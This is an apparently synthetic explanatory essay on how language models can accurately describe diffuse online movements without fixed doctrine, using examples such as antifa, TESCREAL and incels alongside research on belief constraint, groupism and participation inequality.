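# How language models should describe diffuse online movements with no fixed doctrine

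## What a diffuse online movement is, and how a model comes to describe one

A diffuse movement is a set of people who share a name, some themes and an interest in one another's activity, but have no organization with the authority to state what the movement believes. Examples include effective accelerationism, whose adherents want technology, above all artificial intelligence, to develop faster, and antifa, a loose current of militant anti-fascists. ("Adherent" here means anyone who identifies with the movement, including people who never post about it.) Someone who sees one of these names in the news may ask an AI assistant, "What do they believe?" If they were asking about a political party, the assistant could start from its published programme, but effective accelerationists have never voted on a programme, nobody could adopt one on their behalf, and much of their writing is social media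 posts. The assistant will usually answer anyway. How good its answer can be depends on what people who share the name have in common and where the model learned about them.

### Four checks

A group is diffuse to the extent that it lacks a membership roll, a text that members accept as authoritative, a spokesperson they recognise, and a name they agree on. A group with most of these has, or could have, a doctrine, meaning a set of beliefs that a recognised authority or text fixes.

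| | Membership roll | Authoritative text | Recognised spokesperson | Agreed name |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Political party | Usually | Manifesto or platform | Leader | Yes |
| Roman Catholic Church | Baptismal registers | Catechism | Pope and bishops | Yes |
| Campaign group (the Sierra Club) | Paying members | Policies its board adopts | Officers | Yes |
| Hashtag movement (#MeToo) | None | None | None, though reporters often quote Tarana Burke, who started using the phrase in 2006 | Mostly |

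Real cases don't fit the rows neatly. American parties have registered voters where European ones have dues-paying members. The Earth Liberation Front, a radical environmental group, had a name and a website but no membership list. *The Structure of Social Movements* (Gerlach, 2001) reports that the site invited anyone to sabotage development projects in the group's name. A diffuse movement can also contain formal organisations. The Sierra Club, for example, can state its own position on a dam but can't speak for environmentalists as a whole.

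The checks measure authority, not agreement. Many Catholics reject parts of the Catechism, but it is still the Church's teaching, so an assistant can report that teaching correctly without knowing what Catholics privately believe. A diffuse movement has no official teaching to report, so any sentence about what "the movement" believes is a claim about many separate people, and its truth depends on what they think.

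### Many centres, and sometimes no groups at all

Gerlach, an anthropologist, and his colleague Virginia Hine studied several American movements in the late 1960s. At the time, many people, including many inside the movements, assumed that any movement without a central bureaucracy was either disorganised or not yet organised. Gerlach and Hine found that most of the movements had a definite structure without one. They consisted of many groups that split, merged and died out. They had several leaders at a time, often temporary and sometimes rivals, but no one in command. Overlapping membership, travelling speakers, common reading and common enemies linked the groups.

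The ecology movement of 1969 and 1970 included the Sierra Club, founded in 1892, new groups with names like Ecology Freaks and the Food Conspiracy, and many local groups fighting a particular power plant or jetport. Its participants disagreed about whether economic growth was compatible with saving the environment, and whether to work within the rules or take militant direct action. Gerlach writes that no person can claim to speak for such a movement as a whole and no group represents it, although the press often picks out an individual to feature and quote. The movement's name also changed, from the "ecology movement" to "environmentalism" in the late 1970s, and later people spoke of "the Greens".

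Participants did share core themes, often in the form of slogans, and Gerlach points out that people can share such themes because they are ambiguous. The biologist René Dubos coined "thinking globally, acting locally" in 1972 as a warning that global environmental programmes don't translate easily into local action and need tailoring to each place. By the 1980s some environmentalists used the phrase to mean that local actions would add up to good global results. Others used it to mean that global needs override local ones, and still others to claim that their local cause helped fight global poverty and pollution. A description that lists the slogan among the movement's beliefs is accurate about the wording but doesn't show which of several incompatible things a given adherent meant by it.

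Gerlach's movements were still made of groups with newsletters and meetings, but an online movement may have hardly any groups. In *The Logic of Connective Action* (2012), the political scientists Lance Bennett and Alexandra Segerberg distinguish this newer pattern from collective action as scholars had long understood it, in which organisations recruit people and ask them to adopt a common identity and a common way of framing the problem. In connective action, people join by posting something of their own under a phrase loose enough to fit it. One of their examples is "We are the 99 percent", from the Occupy protests of 2011, under which people posted photographs of themselves holding notes about their debts or medical bills, without having to agree on what should happen to the banks. Bennett and Segerberg also describe a hybrid in which established organisations supply the tools but stay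 in the background, so a hashtag can have more organisation behind it than is visible.

Posting under the slogan is good evidence that a person joined in, but weak evidence that they hold any belief beyond the one they wrote down.

### How well one belief predicts another

No study in this tradition has asked the adherents of an online movement individually what they believe to see how well their answers fit together, but a classic study did this for the American electorate. In *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, Converse (1964) used the term "constraint" for how successfully one could predict a person's other attitudes from knowing one of them. If knowing that a man opposes expanding Social Security lets you guess that he also opposes federal aid to education, his beliefs show constraint.

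Converse compared how candidates for Congress in 1958 and a cross-section of the public answered similar questions about domestic and foreign policy. The average association between answers on two domestic issues was 0.53 among the candidates and 0.23 among the public, where zero means no association. Between a domestic and a foreign issue, the candidates' average was 0.25, slightly higher than the public's average for two domestic issues. In 1956 interviews where people talked about the parties in their own words, only 2.5% of the sample relied on an abstract standard such as liberal versus conservative, and another 9% mentioned one without relying on it much. The largest group, 42%, judged parties by whether they would help or hurt particular kinds of people.

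One man in the interviews called himself a strong Socialist because Socialists stood up for the working man against the rich. Yet when asked, he felt strongly that the government should leave things like electric power and housing to private business. Converse doesn't treat him as a fraud. The man had a small, tight set of beliefs about workers and the rich that covered little else, so anyone who inferred the rest of his politics from the label would have been wrong.

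Similar guesses go wrong even about groups with a definite creed. Converse mentions visitors to Shaker communities who expected a horror of technology because they knew other sects that had withdrawn from the world, such as the Amish. In fact, the Shakers prized technology and built a prototype of the washing machine. A language model can easily infer from some of a group's beliefs that it holds the others that "ought" to go with them, because its training text includes so many belief systems in which certain beliefs appear together.

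Converse also explains that observers overestimate constraint because the people they see are not typical. He used his respondents' reports of attending rallies to estimate the makeup of the audience at an average rally. The most politically sophisticated 6% of the electorate made up more than 15% of that audience, and the least sophisticated 21% made up about 1%. Commentators then talk mostly to one another and generalise from those conversations.

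Converse's findings apply only partly to online movements. He studied a whole electorate in the 1950s, and most of those people had not chosen to take an interest in politics. Later researchers have also given ordinary citizens more credit for using general values to reach sensible judgements. Adherents of an online movement did choose it, which makes them more like his rally-goers, and their views may well fit together better than the public's. But the adherents who post the most presumably differ from the quieter ones in roughly the way the rally-goers differed from the electorate.

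Even the well-organised minority may not reason from one belief to another. Besides static constraint, Converse defined a dynamic kind, where changing one belief leads a person to change others. Coppock and Green (2022) looked for dynamic constraint in a sample of political elites and did not find it. They also report an experiment suggesting that elites may be consistent because other people are more likely to chide them when they express inconsistent positions. If so, prominent members of a movement can hold a matching set of views without having derived any of them from the others. An assistant that writes "because they believe in progress, they oppose regulation" is then asserting reasoning that perhaps nobody followed.

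### Cores that move

A movement's ideas can still be described, but not as a list of propositions that everyone accepts. The political theorist Michael Freeden offers a better approach, which treats an ideology as a cluster of concepts that get their meaning from their positions relative to each other. In *Political Philosophy and Ideology*, Freeden (2018) places liberty at the core of liberalism alongside human development and individuality. Placing liberty next to unlimited property accumulation instead produces a noticeably different outlook, still in the name of liberty. Adjacent concepts around the core pull the ideology towards one variant or another, and responses to particular events sit at the periphery.

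In *Rooms with shifting views* (Times Higher Education, 1998), Robert Eccleshall reviews the book in which Freeden worked this out and retells one of its comparisons. A kitchen has a sink and a bedroom has somewhere to sleep, but the other furniture can change. If the occupant of a bedroom starts sleeping in an armchair and puts a cooker where the bed was, it is no longer obvious what to call the room.

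Two people might both want AI to develop as fast as possible, while one also values free markets and the other national military strength. They share a core idea but could still disagree about most laws. So it helps for a description to say which ideas nearly everyone under the movement's name seems to share, and which accompanying ideas vary.

Freeden has recently become less sure that ideological cores are stable. In *Ideology* (2023), he argues that political ideas now circulate in fragments, through tweets and WhatsApp groups, and that cores which used to change slowly have lost much of their influence. "How many tweets transform a message into an ideology?" he asks. He warns against both sweeping generalisation and unmanageable detail. He also distrusts names, because they impose order on material that may have none, and recommends that researchers frequently sample how the fragments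 are shifting. The essay is an experienced observer's judgement and doesn't measure how fast any core has changed. Its advice still seems sound for describing a movement on social media, and it implies that a description should include a date.

Freeden also thinks statistical aggregation is of limited use here, but he seems to understate its value. Without a survey, nobody could say whether one person in five or one in a thousand resembled Converse's Socialist. But a survey alone would have counted everyone who agreed with Dubos's slogan as agreeing with each other. Describing a movement takes both surveys and interpretation of what people mean, and for most online movements nobody has done the survey.

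### Three routes to a model's description

A model first learns to describe a movement during pretraining. Developers gather a very large amount of text, such as web pages, books and forum threads, and have the model predict each next word (or piece of a word) from the words before it. A program then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the model would have given the actual next word a higher score. After enough training, the model is good at producing what tends to follow a phrase like "effective accelerationists believe".

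A model learns from the amount of text, though, which is a poor guide to the number of people because a few users write most of what is posted. The text also mixes adherents with reporters and opponents. Gerlach describes environmentalists and their opponents in the property-rights movement each circulating material that claimed the other side was a conspiracy rather than a popular movement. A model trained on both sorts of material has no dependable record of who wrote which. Its training data also ends at some date, while the movement continues.

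Developers then train the model to act as an assistant. People write sample answers, people or other models compare alternative answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they preferred. Some developers also publish rules for political topics and train their models to follow them.

Judges at this stage who have never heard of a movement can't tell that a list of its five core tenets is wrong, but they can tell that it is clear and well organised. Their judgments therefore probably reward invented coherence at least sometimes, meaning descriptions that present a movement's beliefs as more widely shared or more systematic than the evidence shows. A related error, which researchers call flattening, is to portray a group as more uniform than it is. Training can also leave a model with the habit of giving one paragraph to supporters and one to critics,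 even where the important disagreement is among the supporters.

The last route is retrieval, where the model fetches documents, usually through a web search, to use in its answer. This can bring in recent material and lets the reader check a claim against its source. But the description then depends partly on what the search engine returns. Posts are often behind a login or hard to search, while a manifesto by one well-known adherent is easy to find and quote, so the model may present one person's essay as the doctrine of a movement that has none. If opponents use the movement's name more than adherents do, a search for it will return mostly opponents' writing. Linking to these sources makes the description look better supported than it is.

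It is often impossible to tell from a single answer which route produced an error. Asking the same question several times with search on and several times with it off helps, because a mistake that appears only with search on probably came from the retrieved documents. Distinguishing errors that came from pretraining from those that came from assistant training is harder, and generally requires access to the model from before assistant training.

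### What a good description has to do

A good description is first of all accurate about what nearly all adherents seem to share, where they disagree and, if anyone knows, in what proportions. "Accelerationists oppose regulation" falls short even if many of them do, because it doesn't specify how many and readers will assume a number.

It is also traceable, so a reader can find out who said the thing and when. Freeden holds that describing political ideas always involves selection, because no one can report everything and different observers will weigh the same facts differently. But a reader who can see the sources can at least see what was selected.

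Adherents should be able to recognise themselves in a model's description of their movement. An adherent reading the part about beliefs should agree that some of them do think this, for roughly the reasons given. The description can still include what critics say and what people have done in the movement's name, and adherents don't have to like it.

The description also has to be useful to the outsider who asked for it. This requirement is in tension with the other three, since the most careful account of a diffuse movement would be very long and make almost no definite claims. The person who typed "What do they believe?" wanted a few sentences, and it is reasonable to give them that, provided the answer distinguishes which parts are widely shared, which come from a handful of prominent people, and which nobody has measured.

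## Deciding what the name refers to

An assistant has to decide who counts as an adherent of a movement before it can describe what adherents believe. Counting anyone who identifies with the movement is a reasonable default, but people who write about movements often use other rules without saying so. Three are common. A name rule counts people who use the name for themselves. A belief rule counts people who hold certain views, whatever they call themselves. A network rule counts people with ties to one another, such as following, citing or funding.

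Suppose some people online use the name "Slowpath" for the view that new apps should reach the public more slowly. A pollster with perfect information finds 4,400 people with some connection to this idea and asks each one whether the government should license new apps.

| Who they are | People | Use the name | Want slower releases | In the network | Want licensing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
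| Organisers and regular posters | 200 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 180 |
| Quiet adherents | 500 | Yes | Yes | No | 250 |
| People who like the style (old phones, paper maps) | 300 | Yes | No | No | 30 |
| People who agree but never use the name | 3,300 | No | Yes | No | 570 |
| Reporters and critics who follow the organisers | 100 | No | No | Yes | 30 |

Under the name rule, 1,000 people count, and 460 of them (46%) want licensing. Under the belief rule, 4,000 count, and 1,000 (25%) want it. Under the network rule, only 300 count, but 210 (70%) want it. So "Most Slowpath people want apps licensed" is true under the network rule and false under the other two. A bigger or better survey wouldn't change this, since the pollster already has everyone's answer.

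Another problem with the belief rule is that it guarantees agreement. It covers only people who want slower releases, but just 70% of people who use the name want them. A writer who selects adherents by their beliefs and then reports that they all share those beliefs has discovered nothing, and can easily make the movement seem more coherent than it is.

The name rule is usually the best place to start for the ordinary question "What do they believe?" It works badly when people use the name as a joke or avoid it because it has become embarrassing. The belief rule suits questions about how popular an idea is. The network rule suits questions about influence, though someone has to remove reporters and critics from the network first.

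### A label that critics coined

The name rule is little use for TESCREAL, a label that its targets mostly didn't choose. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who used to belong to one of the movements it covers, coined it while writing a paper. They wanted to explain why companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. The letters stand for:

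- Transhumanism, which favours using technology to enhance human bodies and minds far beyond their present limits.
- Extropianism, the first organised form of modern transhumanism, which began in the late 1980s and is now mostly defunct.
- Singularitarianism, which expects technological change to outrun human understanding, perhaps because AI starts improving itself.
- Cosmism, in its modern form a hope of spreading through space and re-engineering the universe.
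- Rationalism, a community that grew up around the website LessWrong and tries to reason better.
- Effective altruism, a community that uses evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible.
- Longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

The acronym began as a way to save words. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a public conversation with Gebru, Torres gave the example of the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Describing him meant explaining that he was a transhumanist, took part in the Extropian movement, expected the singularity, was a close colleague of the leading modern cosmist, had close ties to Rationalists and effective altruists, and helped found longtermism. Doing this for one person after another made the paper unmanageable.

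The abbreviation soon became the name of a worldview and of the people who hold it. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres explains that a "TESCREAList" is someone who endorses most or all of the bundle. Later in the article, the word covers "anyone who’s linked to more than one of these ideologies", with examples including Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The article thus moves from defining the word by belief to something much closer to defining it by association. A volunteer at an effective altruist charity who also posts on LessWrong would fit the later definition without having any opinion about space colonies or immortality. Torres mentions one person who applied the word to himself, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who for a while had it in his Twitter profile, though it's hard to tell from a profile whether he was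 serious.

In a 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres argue that four things join the strands, according to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. First, the strands have common roots in early twentieth-century eugenics, and their present-day communities overlap. Second, they share an expectation of either utopia or apocalypse. Third, they share discriminatory attitudes, including a preoccupation with IQ. Fourth, they have great influence, helped by tens of billions of dollars from current and former billionaires. DAIR, Gebru's research institute, concludes in a piece also titled *The TESCREAL Bundle* that the movement to build AGI harms marginalised groups while using the language of safety to avoid accountability.

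### Overlap, ancestry and belief

This argument combines claims about people, about the history of ideas and about present beliefs, and each kind needs its own evidence.

The movements do share some prominent figures, such as Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who founded LessWrong and, by Torres's account, had been in the early Extropian movement with Bostrom. But nearly all the examples are famous, and famous members of a movement are the most likely to have ties to other movements, much as Converse's rally-goers were unusually sophisticated about politics. The examples can't show what fraction of ordinary effective altruists have any connection with cosmism. In an interview for the magazine Mindplex, RU Sirius, a longtime associate of transhumanism, asked Torres whether many people accept the whole bundle. He proposed polling readers and veterans of transhumanist culture,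 which is the right kind of evidence, although a magazine's readers would be a poor sample.

Some of the ancestry is also well documented. Longtermism grew out of effective altruism in the 2010s, and the early transhumanists included Julian Huxley, who was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. The dispute is over what this ancestry implies. The essay *Against TESCREALISM* traces effective altruism to the philosophers Peter Singer, William MacAskill and Toby Ord instead, and objects that having a eugenicist great-great-grandfather doesn't make anyone a eugenicist. It seems right that descent doesn't settle what people believe now, but it may explain why separate communities use the same vocabulary and worry about the same scenarios, and it is a reason to check whether old attitudes survived. Gebru and Torres did check, and they quote statements by leading figures. Those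 statements are evidence about the people who made them, but showing that an attitude is "pervasive" in a community would require a sample of the community.

The people who coined the label are less sure of a shared belief than the label implies. In the conversation Truthdig published, Gebru says the "REAL" strands (Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism) don't have to be transhumanist, and suggests that the common element is an urge to maximise some sort of utility. Torres replies that transhumanists, effective altruists and longtermists need not be utilitarians, although utilitarianism has hugely influenced them. The remaining candidate is the techno-utopian vision, but *Against TESCREALISM* offers the counterexample of Tomasik, an effective altruist who mainly wants to prevent extreme suffering and opposes both creating digital minds and colonising space.

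The best-known objection is Brennan's essay *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, in the magazine Asterisk. Brennan argues that Torres writes as if anyone who believes one of these ideas believes all the others, when many effective altruists worry about advanced AI without accepting transhumanism or Extropianism. Torres has since said that an effective altruist who works only on poverty or animal welfare wouldn't count as a TESCREAList. That makes Torres's claim easier to defend, but it also means the "EA" in the acronym doesn't stand for effective altruism as a whole.

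Brennan also makes the best case for the label. Yudkowsky wants AI research paused indefinitely because he expects it to wipe out humanity, while Andreessen thinks delay will cost the lives of people AI could have saved. They can have this argument only because they both assume that human minds aren't special, that the future will get very strange very quickly, and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who both think citizens should choose their leaders by voting. A medieval peasant would notice this shared belief at once and would need a term for it, such as "liberal democracy". People stop noticing their assumptions when they mostly talk to others who share them, so members' denials that there is a pattern are only weak evidence against one.

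But the peasant would be badly wrong to conclude that Republicans and Democrats belong to one party, and couldn't predict a senator's vote from the fact that she accepts elections. A label for shared assumptions can explain the background to a debate and still be nearly useless for predicting what a given person thinks. One check is to ask which opinions the label rules out. If "TESCREAList" covers both Yudkowsky and Andreessen, readers can't infer from it what someone wants done about AI.

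Scholars still use the label TESCREAL. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness and AI safety, uses it as an analytic term and refers to "members of the TESCREAL bundle". *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) is more careful, describing a set of "distinct but overlapping communities" and attributing the acronym to critics. The second wording is better for an assistant because it claims only that the communities overlap.

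### Categories and actors

Torres also writes of the "central aims" of "the TESCREAL community", as though the list of seven could itself have aims. In *Ethnicity without groups*, the sociologist Rogers Brubaker calls this habit "groupism", the tendency to treat sharply bounded, internally uniform groups as the basic units of social life and the main protagonists of its conflicts.

He separates groups from categories. In his demanding sense of the word, members of a group recognise one another, communicate, feel solidarity and can act together. A category is a way of sorting people, and at best a basis on which a group might form. People don't form a group merely by placing themselves in a category, so even the name rule may pick out people who have never dealt with each other.

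Brubaker argues that the actor is usually an organisation. The IRA claimed to act for the Catholic Irish, but the IRA itself had the members and the weapons, and how far it represented anyone else was a separate question. He allows for exceptions, such as riots in which much of the violence is fairly spontaneous. Loud conflict doesn't prove that groups are solid, either. In the 1990s he did fieldwork in Cluj, a Romanian city where nationalist politicians had been fighting over Hungarian and Romanian identity since 1989, and found that residents generally had little sense of belonging to opposed groups.

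Brubaker limits his argument to ethnicity, race and nation, though he notes that groupism is a wider habit. The argument seems to apply fairly easily to diffuse movements, since their names are also easy to use as the subject of a verb. The practical advice is to use a specific actor as the subject instead. Someone can check the claim "Three men carrying antifa flags broke the windows", whereas "antifa broke the windows" suggests a decision by a body that may not exist.

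Naming a group can also help create it. Political leaders who invoke a group, Brubaker writes, are often trying to call it into being. In the late 1990s the small Kosovo Liberation Army stepped up its attacks to provoke Serbian reprisals. The violence that followed made both Albanians and Serbs in Kosovo more cohesive, so cohesion was the result of the conflict rather than its cause. A description that exaggerates a movement's unity could become more accurate once governments and opponents act on it, which is another reason to put a date on descriptions.

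### When a government picks the definition

The choice of definition for antifa has legal consequences. Socialist groups opposed to Hitler used the name in Germany in the early 1930s, as Sobhan reports in *Trump labels Antifa as 'domestic terrorist organization'* (2025). Some people in the United States now call themselves antifa, and their opponents also apply the name to people who may not.

Sources with opposed politics have described antifa in much the same way. A House Republican Policy Committee memo quotes the Congressional Research Service's finding that the American movement "appears to be decentralized, consisting of independent, radical, like-minded groups and individuals". The same passage adds that some members are willing to commit crimes, including violent ones, to promote their beliefs. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Designating Antifa as a Domestic Terrorist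 Organization* (2025) also reports that scholars class antifa as decentralised, and notes that it isn't a registered nonprofit or corporation.

On 22 September 2025, twelve days after the assassination of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, President Trump signed *Designating Antifa as a Domestic Terrorist Organization* (Federal Register, 2025). The order's opening section describes antifa as a "militarist, anarchist enterprise" that explicitly calls for the overthrow of the government, recruits and trains young Americans, and hides its sources of money. That describes an organisation with something like a doctrine, but the order cites no document in which antifa calls for this and names no leader or member.

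The next section directs federal agencies to use "all applicable authorities" against illegal operations that antifa or "any person claiming to act on behalf of Antifa" carried out or materially supported, and against people who fund such operations. This is close to a name rule, because someone who commits a crime and announces that it was for antifa falls within the wording even if they have never met another anti-fascist. For anyone who makes no such claim, the government would presumably need to show a connection to "Antifa", and the order doesn't define what that would be. The text is narrower than the headlines suggested. It concerns illegal operations, has to be carried out consistently with existing law, and doesn't make it a crime to call oneself antifa.

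It was unclear from the start whether the designation has any legal force of its own. Federal law provides for listing foreign terrorist organisations but not domestic ones, as Bloomberg Law's *Trump Signs Order Designating Antifa as Domestic Terrorist Group* explains. The House Republican memo describes the order as the first time a president had designated a domestic group. The day after the signing, WHYY's *What to know after Trump classifies decentralized antifa movement* (2025) called antifa an umbrella term and "not a singular entity", and reported that it was unclear whether the president could make such a designation. Three days after the order, the White House issued a presidential memorandum, NSPM-7, which set out a wider federal strategy on "organized political violence", according to HSToday's *White House Issues Sweeping Domestic Terrorism Strategy to Combat Political Violence*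 (2025).

When someone asks whether antifa is a terrorist organisation, an assistant should say that the US president designated it as one in September 2025. It should also explain that the designation is not evidence that antifa is an organisation, and that the Congressional Research Service's description suggests it isn't. Enforcement and court rulings can change the legal position, so the assistant should search for the latest information before describing it.

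### Names that drift

A label's meaning can also drift from the definition its coiners gave it. The coiners of TESCREAL used it for seven movements with influence in AI, but *Against TESCREALISM* quotes a Washington Spectator article by Dave Troy that treats the TESCREAL ideologies as integral to "the Eurasianist worldview" and aligned with Vladimir Putin's agenda. *Professional Philosophy in the Age of Neoreaction*, an essay on the blog its her factory, glosses TESCREAL as "neoreaction that leans analytic", which places it within an anti-democratic current on the right. A model trained on all these uses may blend them and attribute sympathy for Putin to effective altruists because one writer extended the term that way.

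*Against TESCREALISM* explains why loosely defined labels work well as insults. Someone who wants to attack democracy can invent "Demotism", define it as rule in the name of the people, and so group democracy with fascism and communism, which have terrible records. Almost anything can be put in a category like this, so belonging to one proves very little. The objection is less damaging to TESCREAL than the essay suggests, because the overlap among leading figures means the grouping isn't arbitrary. But it does count against inferring that someone in the bundle holds the worst view found in it.

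An assistant should explain a name even if it began as an insult. People who see the word "TESCREAL" in an article need to know what it means, and the critics who use it have an argument that deserves an accurate account. But the assistant should avoid using the name in its own voice for people who reject it.

### A procedure

1. Find out who coined the name and what for. If critics or a government supplied it, mention that in the first sentence or two.
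2. Find out who accepts it. Distinguish people who use it for themselves from people to whom others apply it, and say so if nearly everyone it covers rejects it.
3. Choose a sense and state it. If the name has several, use the one that fits the user's question, and mention another only if the answer would change.
4. Answer about a narrower group when the question has opposite answers for different people under the name, or when the evidence covers only some of them. A question about what "TESCREALists" think of AI risk needs separate answers for Yudkowsky and Andreessen. A question about violence "by antifa" needs the names of the people or groups involved, if anyone knows them.

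For TESCREAL, a short answer might read: "TESCREAL is a label that two critics, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, coined for seven overlapping movements and ideas, including transhumanism and effective altruism. They argue that the seven share roots in eugenics and drive the race to build AGI. Several well-known people have been involved in more than one of them, but many of those involved don't accept the label or hold all the views. If you saw it applied to a particular person or group, I can tell you what they have said themselves."

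## How heavy posters skew the record a model learns from

Most of the evidence of what people in a diffuse online movement think comes from posts, and a small share of people write most of them, a pattern called participation inequality. If the people who post most think differently from the rest, a description based on their posts misrepresents the movement. A model can pick up this distortion from its training text or from pages it finds in a search.

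### From people to posts

In *The Tip of the Iceberg*, Oswald and colleagues (2025) conclude from earlier research that, across periods, platforms and cultures, a few very active users write most political content and most users read without writing anything. They call this the gap between production and consumption. Iyer (2025), in *What a New Study Reveals About the 'Production-Consumption Gap' on Social Media*, quotes their warning that the most outspoken users can mislead observers about both how much opinions vary and which way the majority leans. When researchers publish findings based on posts, the error can spread to people who don't use social media, and it can affect the positions that legislators take.

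How unequal posting looks depends on who is counted. Kim and Noh (2025), in *Disproportionate Voices*, analysed 260 million comments that 6.2 million people left on Naver News, South Korea's largest news platform, between 2008 and 2020. The most active 10% of commenters wrote half of the comments, and the least active half wrote 15%. Commenting was most unequal on politics, and inequality jumped during presidential elections. The University of Bath's *The (not so) funhouse mirror factory* reports much greater inequality, with 10% of users producing over 90% of political content. The figures probably differ partly because Kim and Noh counted only people who had commented at least once. According to Ofcom's *Passive social media use, AI companionship and online side hustles*, 49% of adult social media users in the UK now post, share or comment, down from 61% in 2024, so a count of commenters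 can leave out half the users or more.

Heavy posters don't necessarily hold unusual opinions. Kim and Noh found that frequent commenters were more likely to write hostile comments, but two people can hold the same opinion and differ in how rudely they put it. *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020-2024* (2025) uses American survey data that bears more directly on opinion. On Facebook and Twitter/X, people with mixed feelings about the two parties posted least. On Twitter/X, Democrats posted most in 2020, and strong Republicans posted most in 2024. A model that learned about American politics from tweets would therefore pick up opposite skews from the two years.

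### Three per cent of accounts, a third of the comments

Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025), in *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, asked US adults what share of active Reddit accounts had posted at least one severely toxic comment over 18 months. The average guess across three studies was about 41%. The measured share was 3.1%, according to Kumar, Hancock and colleagues (2022) in *Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit*. Those accounts wrote 33.3% of all comments on the site.

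That last figure includes everything the accounts wrote, not just their toxic comments. Toxic comments made up only 0.8% of Reddit's content, so roughly one in forty comments from these accounts was toxic.

In the first study, respondents guessed that toxic accounts wrote 38% of comments, which was nearly right. But on average they also thought that these accounts made up 38% of all accounts, as if toxic accounts and other accounts posted equally often. Confusion about what "toxic" meant doesn't explain the error. In the second study, people were good at identifying which sample comments the researchers' classifier had marked as toxic, but 177 of the 185 still overestimated the number of toxic accounts.

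The 3.1% depends heavily on the classifier's threshold. Kumar and colleagues counted an account if any of its comments scored above 0.9 for severe toxicity. When Lee and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.5, the share of accounts rose to 33.1%, not far below what people had guessed. But the lower threshold isn't clearly better, because when Kumar and colleagues read samples of comments that passed it, they agreed that the comments were toxic only 56% of the time for accounts already known to be toxic, and 19% for other accounts.

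Heavy posters are also more likely to be counted as toxic, since one flagged comment is enough. Suppose the classifier flags one comment in a thousand, whoever wrote it. A person who writes ten comments has a 1% chance of being counted, and a person who writes a thousand has a 63% chance. The toxic accounts would mostly be heavy posters even if everyone were equally toxic. Kumar and colleagues tried requiring up to five toxic comments and got similar results, but that rule over-represents heavy posters even more.

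Someone studying a movement can make the same mistake by counting "accounts that have ever praised violence" and then remarking on how much those accounts post.

### A correction for posting rates

If posting rates are known, a little algebra turns a share of posts into a share of people. Let p be the share of adherents who hold some view, and suppose they post r times as much, on average, as adherents who don't hold it. If each non-holder writes one post, then for every adherent there are (1 − p) posts from non-holders and pr posts from holders. The holders' share of all posts is

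s = pr / (pr + 1 − p)

With p = 3% and r = 16, this is 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.97), or about 33%. The Reddit figures themselves imply an r of about 15.6. (Lee and colleagues also give a ratio of 1 to 11, but that compares the accounts' share of users with their share of comments.) Someone who starts from the posts needs the formula the other way round:

p = s / (s + r(1 − s))

The table uses it to show what share of people hold a view, given its share of posts.

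| Share of posts | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 | r = 5 | r = 16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 33% | 20% | 11% | 5% | 2% |
| 50% | 67% | 50% | 33% | 17% | 6% |
| 80% | 89% | 80% | 67% | 44% | 20% |
| 95% | 97% | 95% | 90% | 79% | 54% |

A view that fills 80% of the posts could be held by a fifth of the people, or by nearly everyone if its holders post less often than the rest.

r compares people who hold the view with people who don't, not heavy posters with light ones. Take the invented Slowpath movement again, where 1,000 people use the name and 46% of them want the government to license apps. Suppose the 200 organisers each post 50 times a month and everyone else posts once. Supporters of licensing would write 86% of the posts. The organisers post 50 times as much as the others, but r is only about 7, because many supporters are quiet and a few organisers are opponents. If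 organisers supported licensing at the same rate as everyone else, r would be 1 and supporters would write 46% of the posts, matching their share of the movement, however unequal the posting.

### Why r is rarely known

To calculate r, someone has to sort adherents, including the silent ones, into those who hold the view and those who don't. Anyone who has done that already knows p and doesn't need the correction. Using r from another case is risky, because it changes with the platform, the year and the question. People who care about licensing may post about it constantly and never mention taxes.

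The formula is more useful for testing the claim "most adherents believe this", which is true only if r is below s / (1 − s). When 80% of posts express a view, the claim is false if holders post more than four times as much as the others. That ratio is not extreme, so 80% of posts is weak evidence for "most". When 99% of posts express the view, the claim is false only if holders post more than 99 times as much.

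Silent adherents are harder to correct for because they leave no record of their views. Suppose a quarter of a movement's adherents post, and 90% of that quarter hold a view. The figure for all adherents could be anywhere from 22.5% to 97.5%, depending on what the other three-quarters think. Collecting more posts from the same people doesn't narrow this range.

Researchers can study people who don't post if they recruit them first. *A Collective Field Experiment Disentangling Participation in Online Political Discussions* describes a study that assigned 520 Americans to six private Reddit communities to discuss 20 political issues over four weeks, so the researchers knew who was staying quiet. TU Dresden's *New Paper* (2025) reports that paying participants made participation more equal. This suggests that at least some of the quiet participants had something to say but hadn't thought it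 worth the effort. These were strangers in a study, and a movement's quiet adherents may have other reasons for not posting, such as fear of being attacked by the loud ones.

Telling readers who writes the posts also seems to help. When Lee and colleagues gave people the true figures about harmful posters, those people saw less moral decline among Americans than a control group did, though their general cynicism didn't change.

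### Incels on a forum and in surveys

Incels, short for "involuntary celibates", are men who build an identity around being unable to find a sexual or romantic partner. Researchers have both scraped their online posts and surveyed them directly, which is rare for an online movement.

For *The Incelosphere* (2022), the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, scraped 1.18 million posts from the busiest section of the largest incel forum, covering January 2021 to July 2022. The forum had 17,118 members, of whom 4,057 posted in that period, and 406 of those wrote 74.6% of the posts. On average, each of the 406 wrote about 26 times as many posts as the other posters, or about 120 times as many as the other members, including those who didn't post. CREST's *Incel and the Incelosphere* likewise reports that the vast majority of UK-based users contribute few posts.

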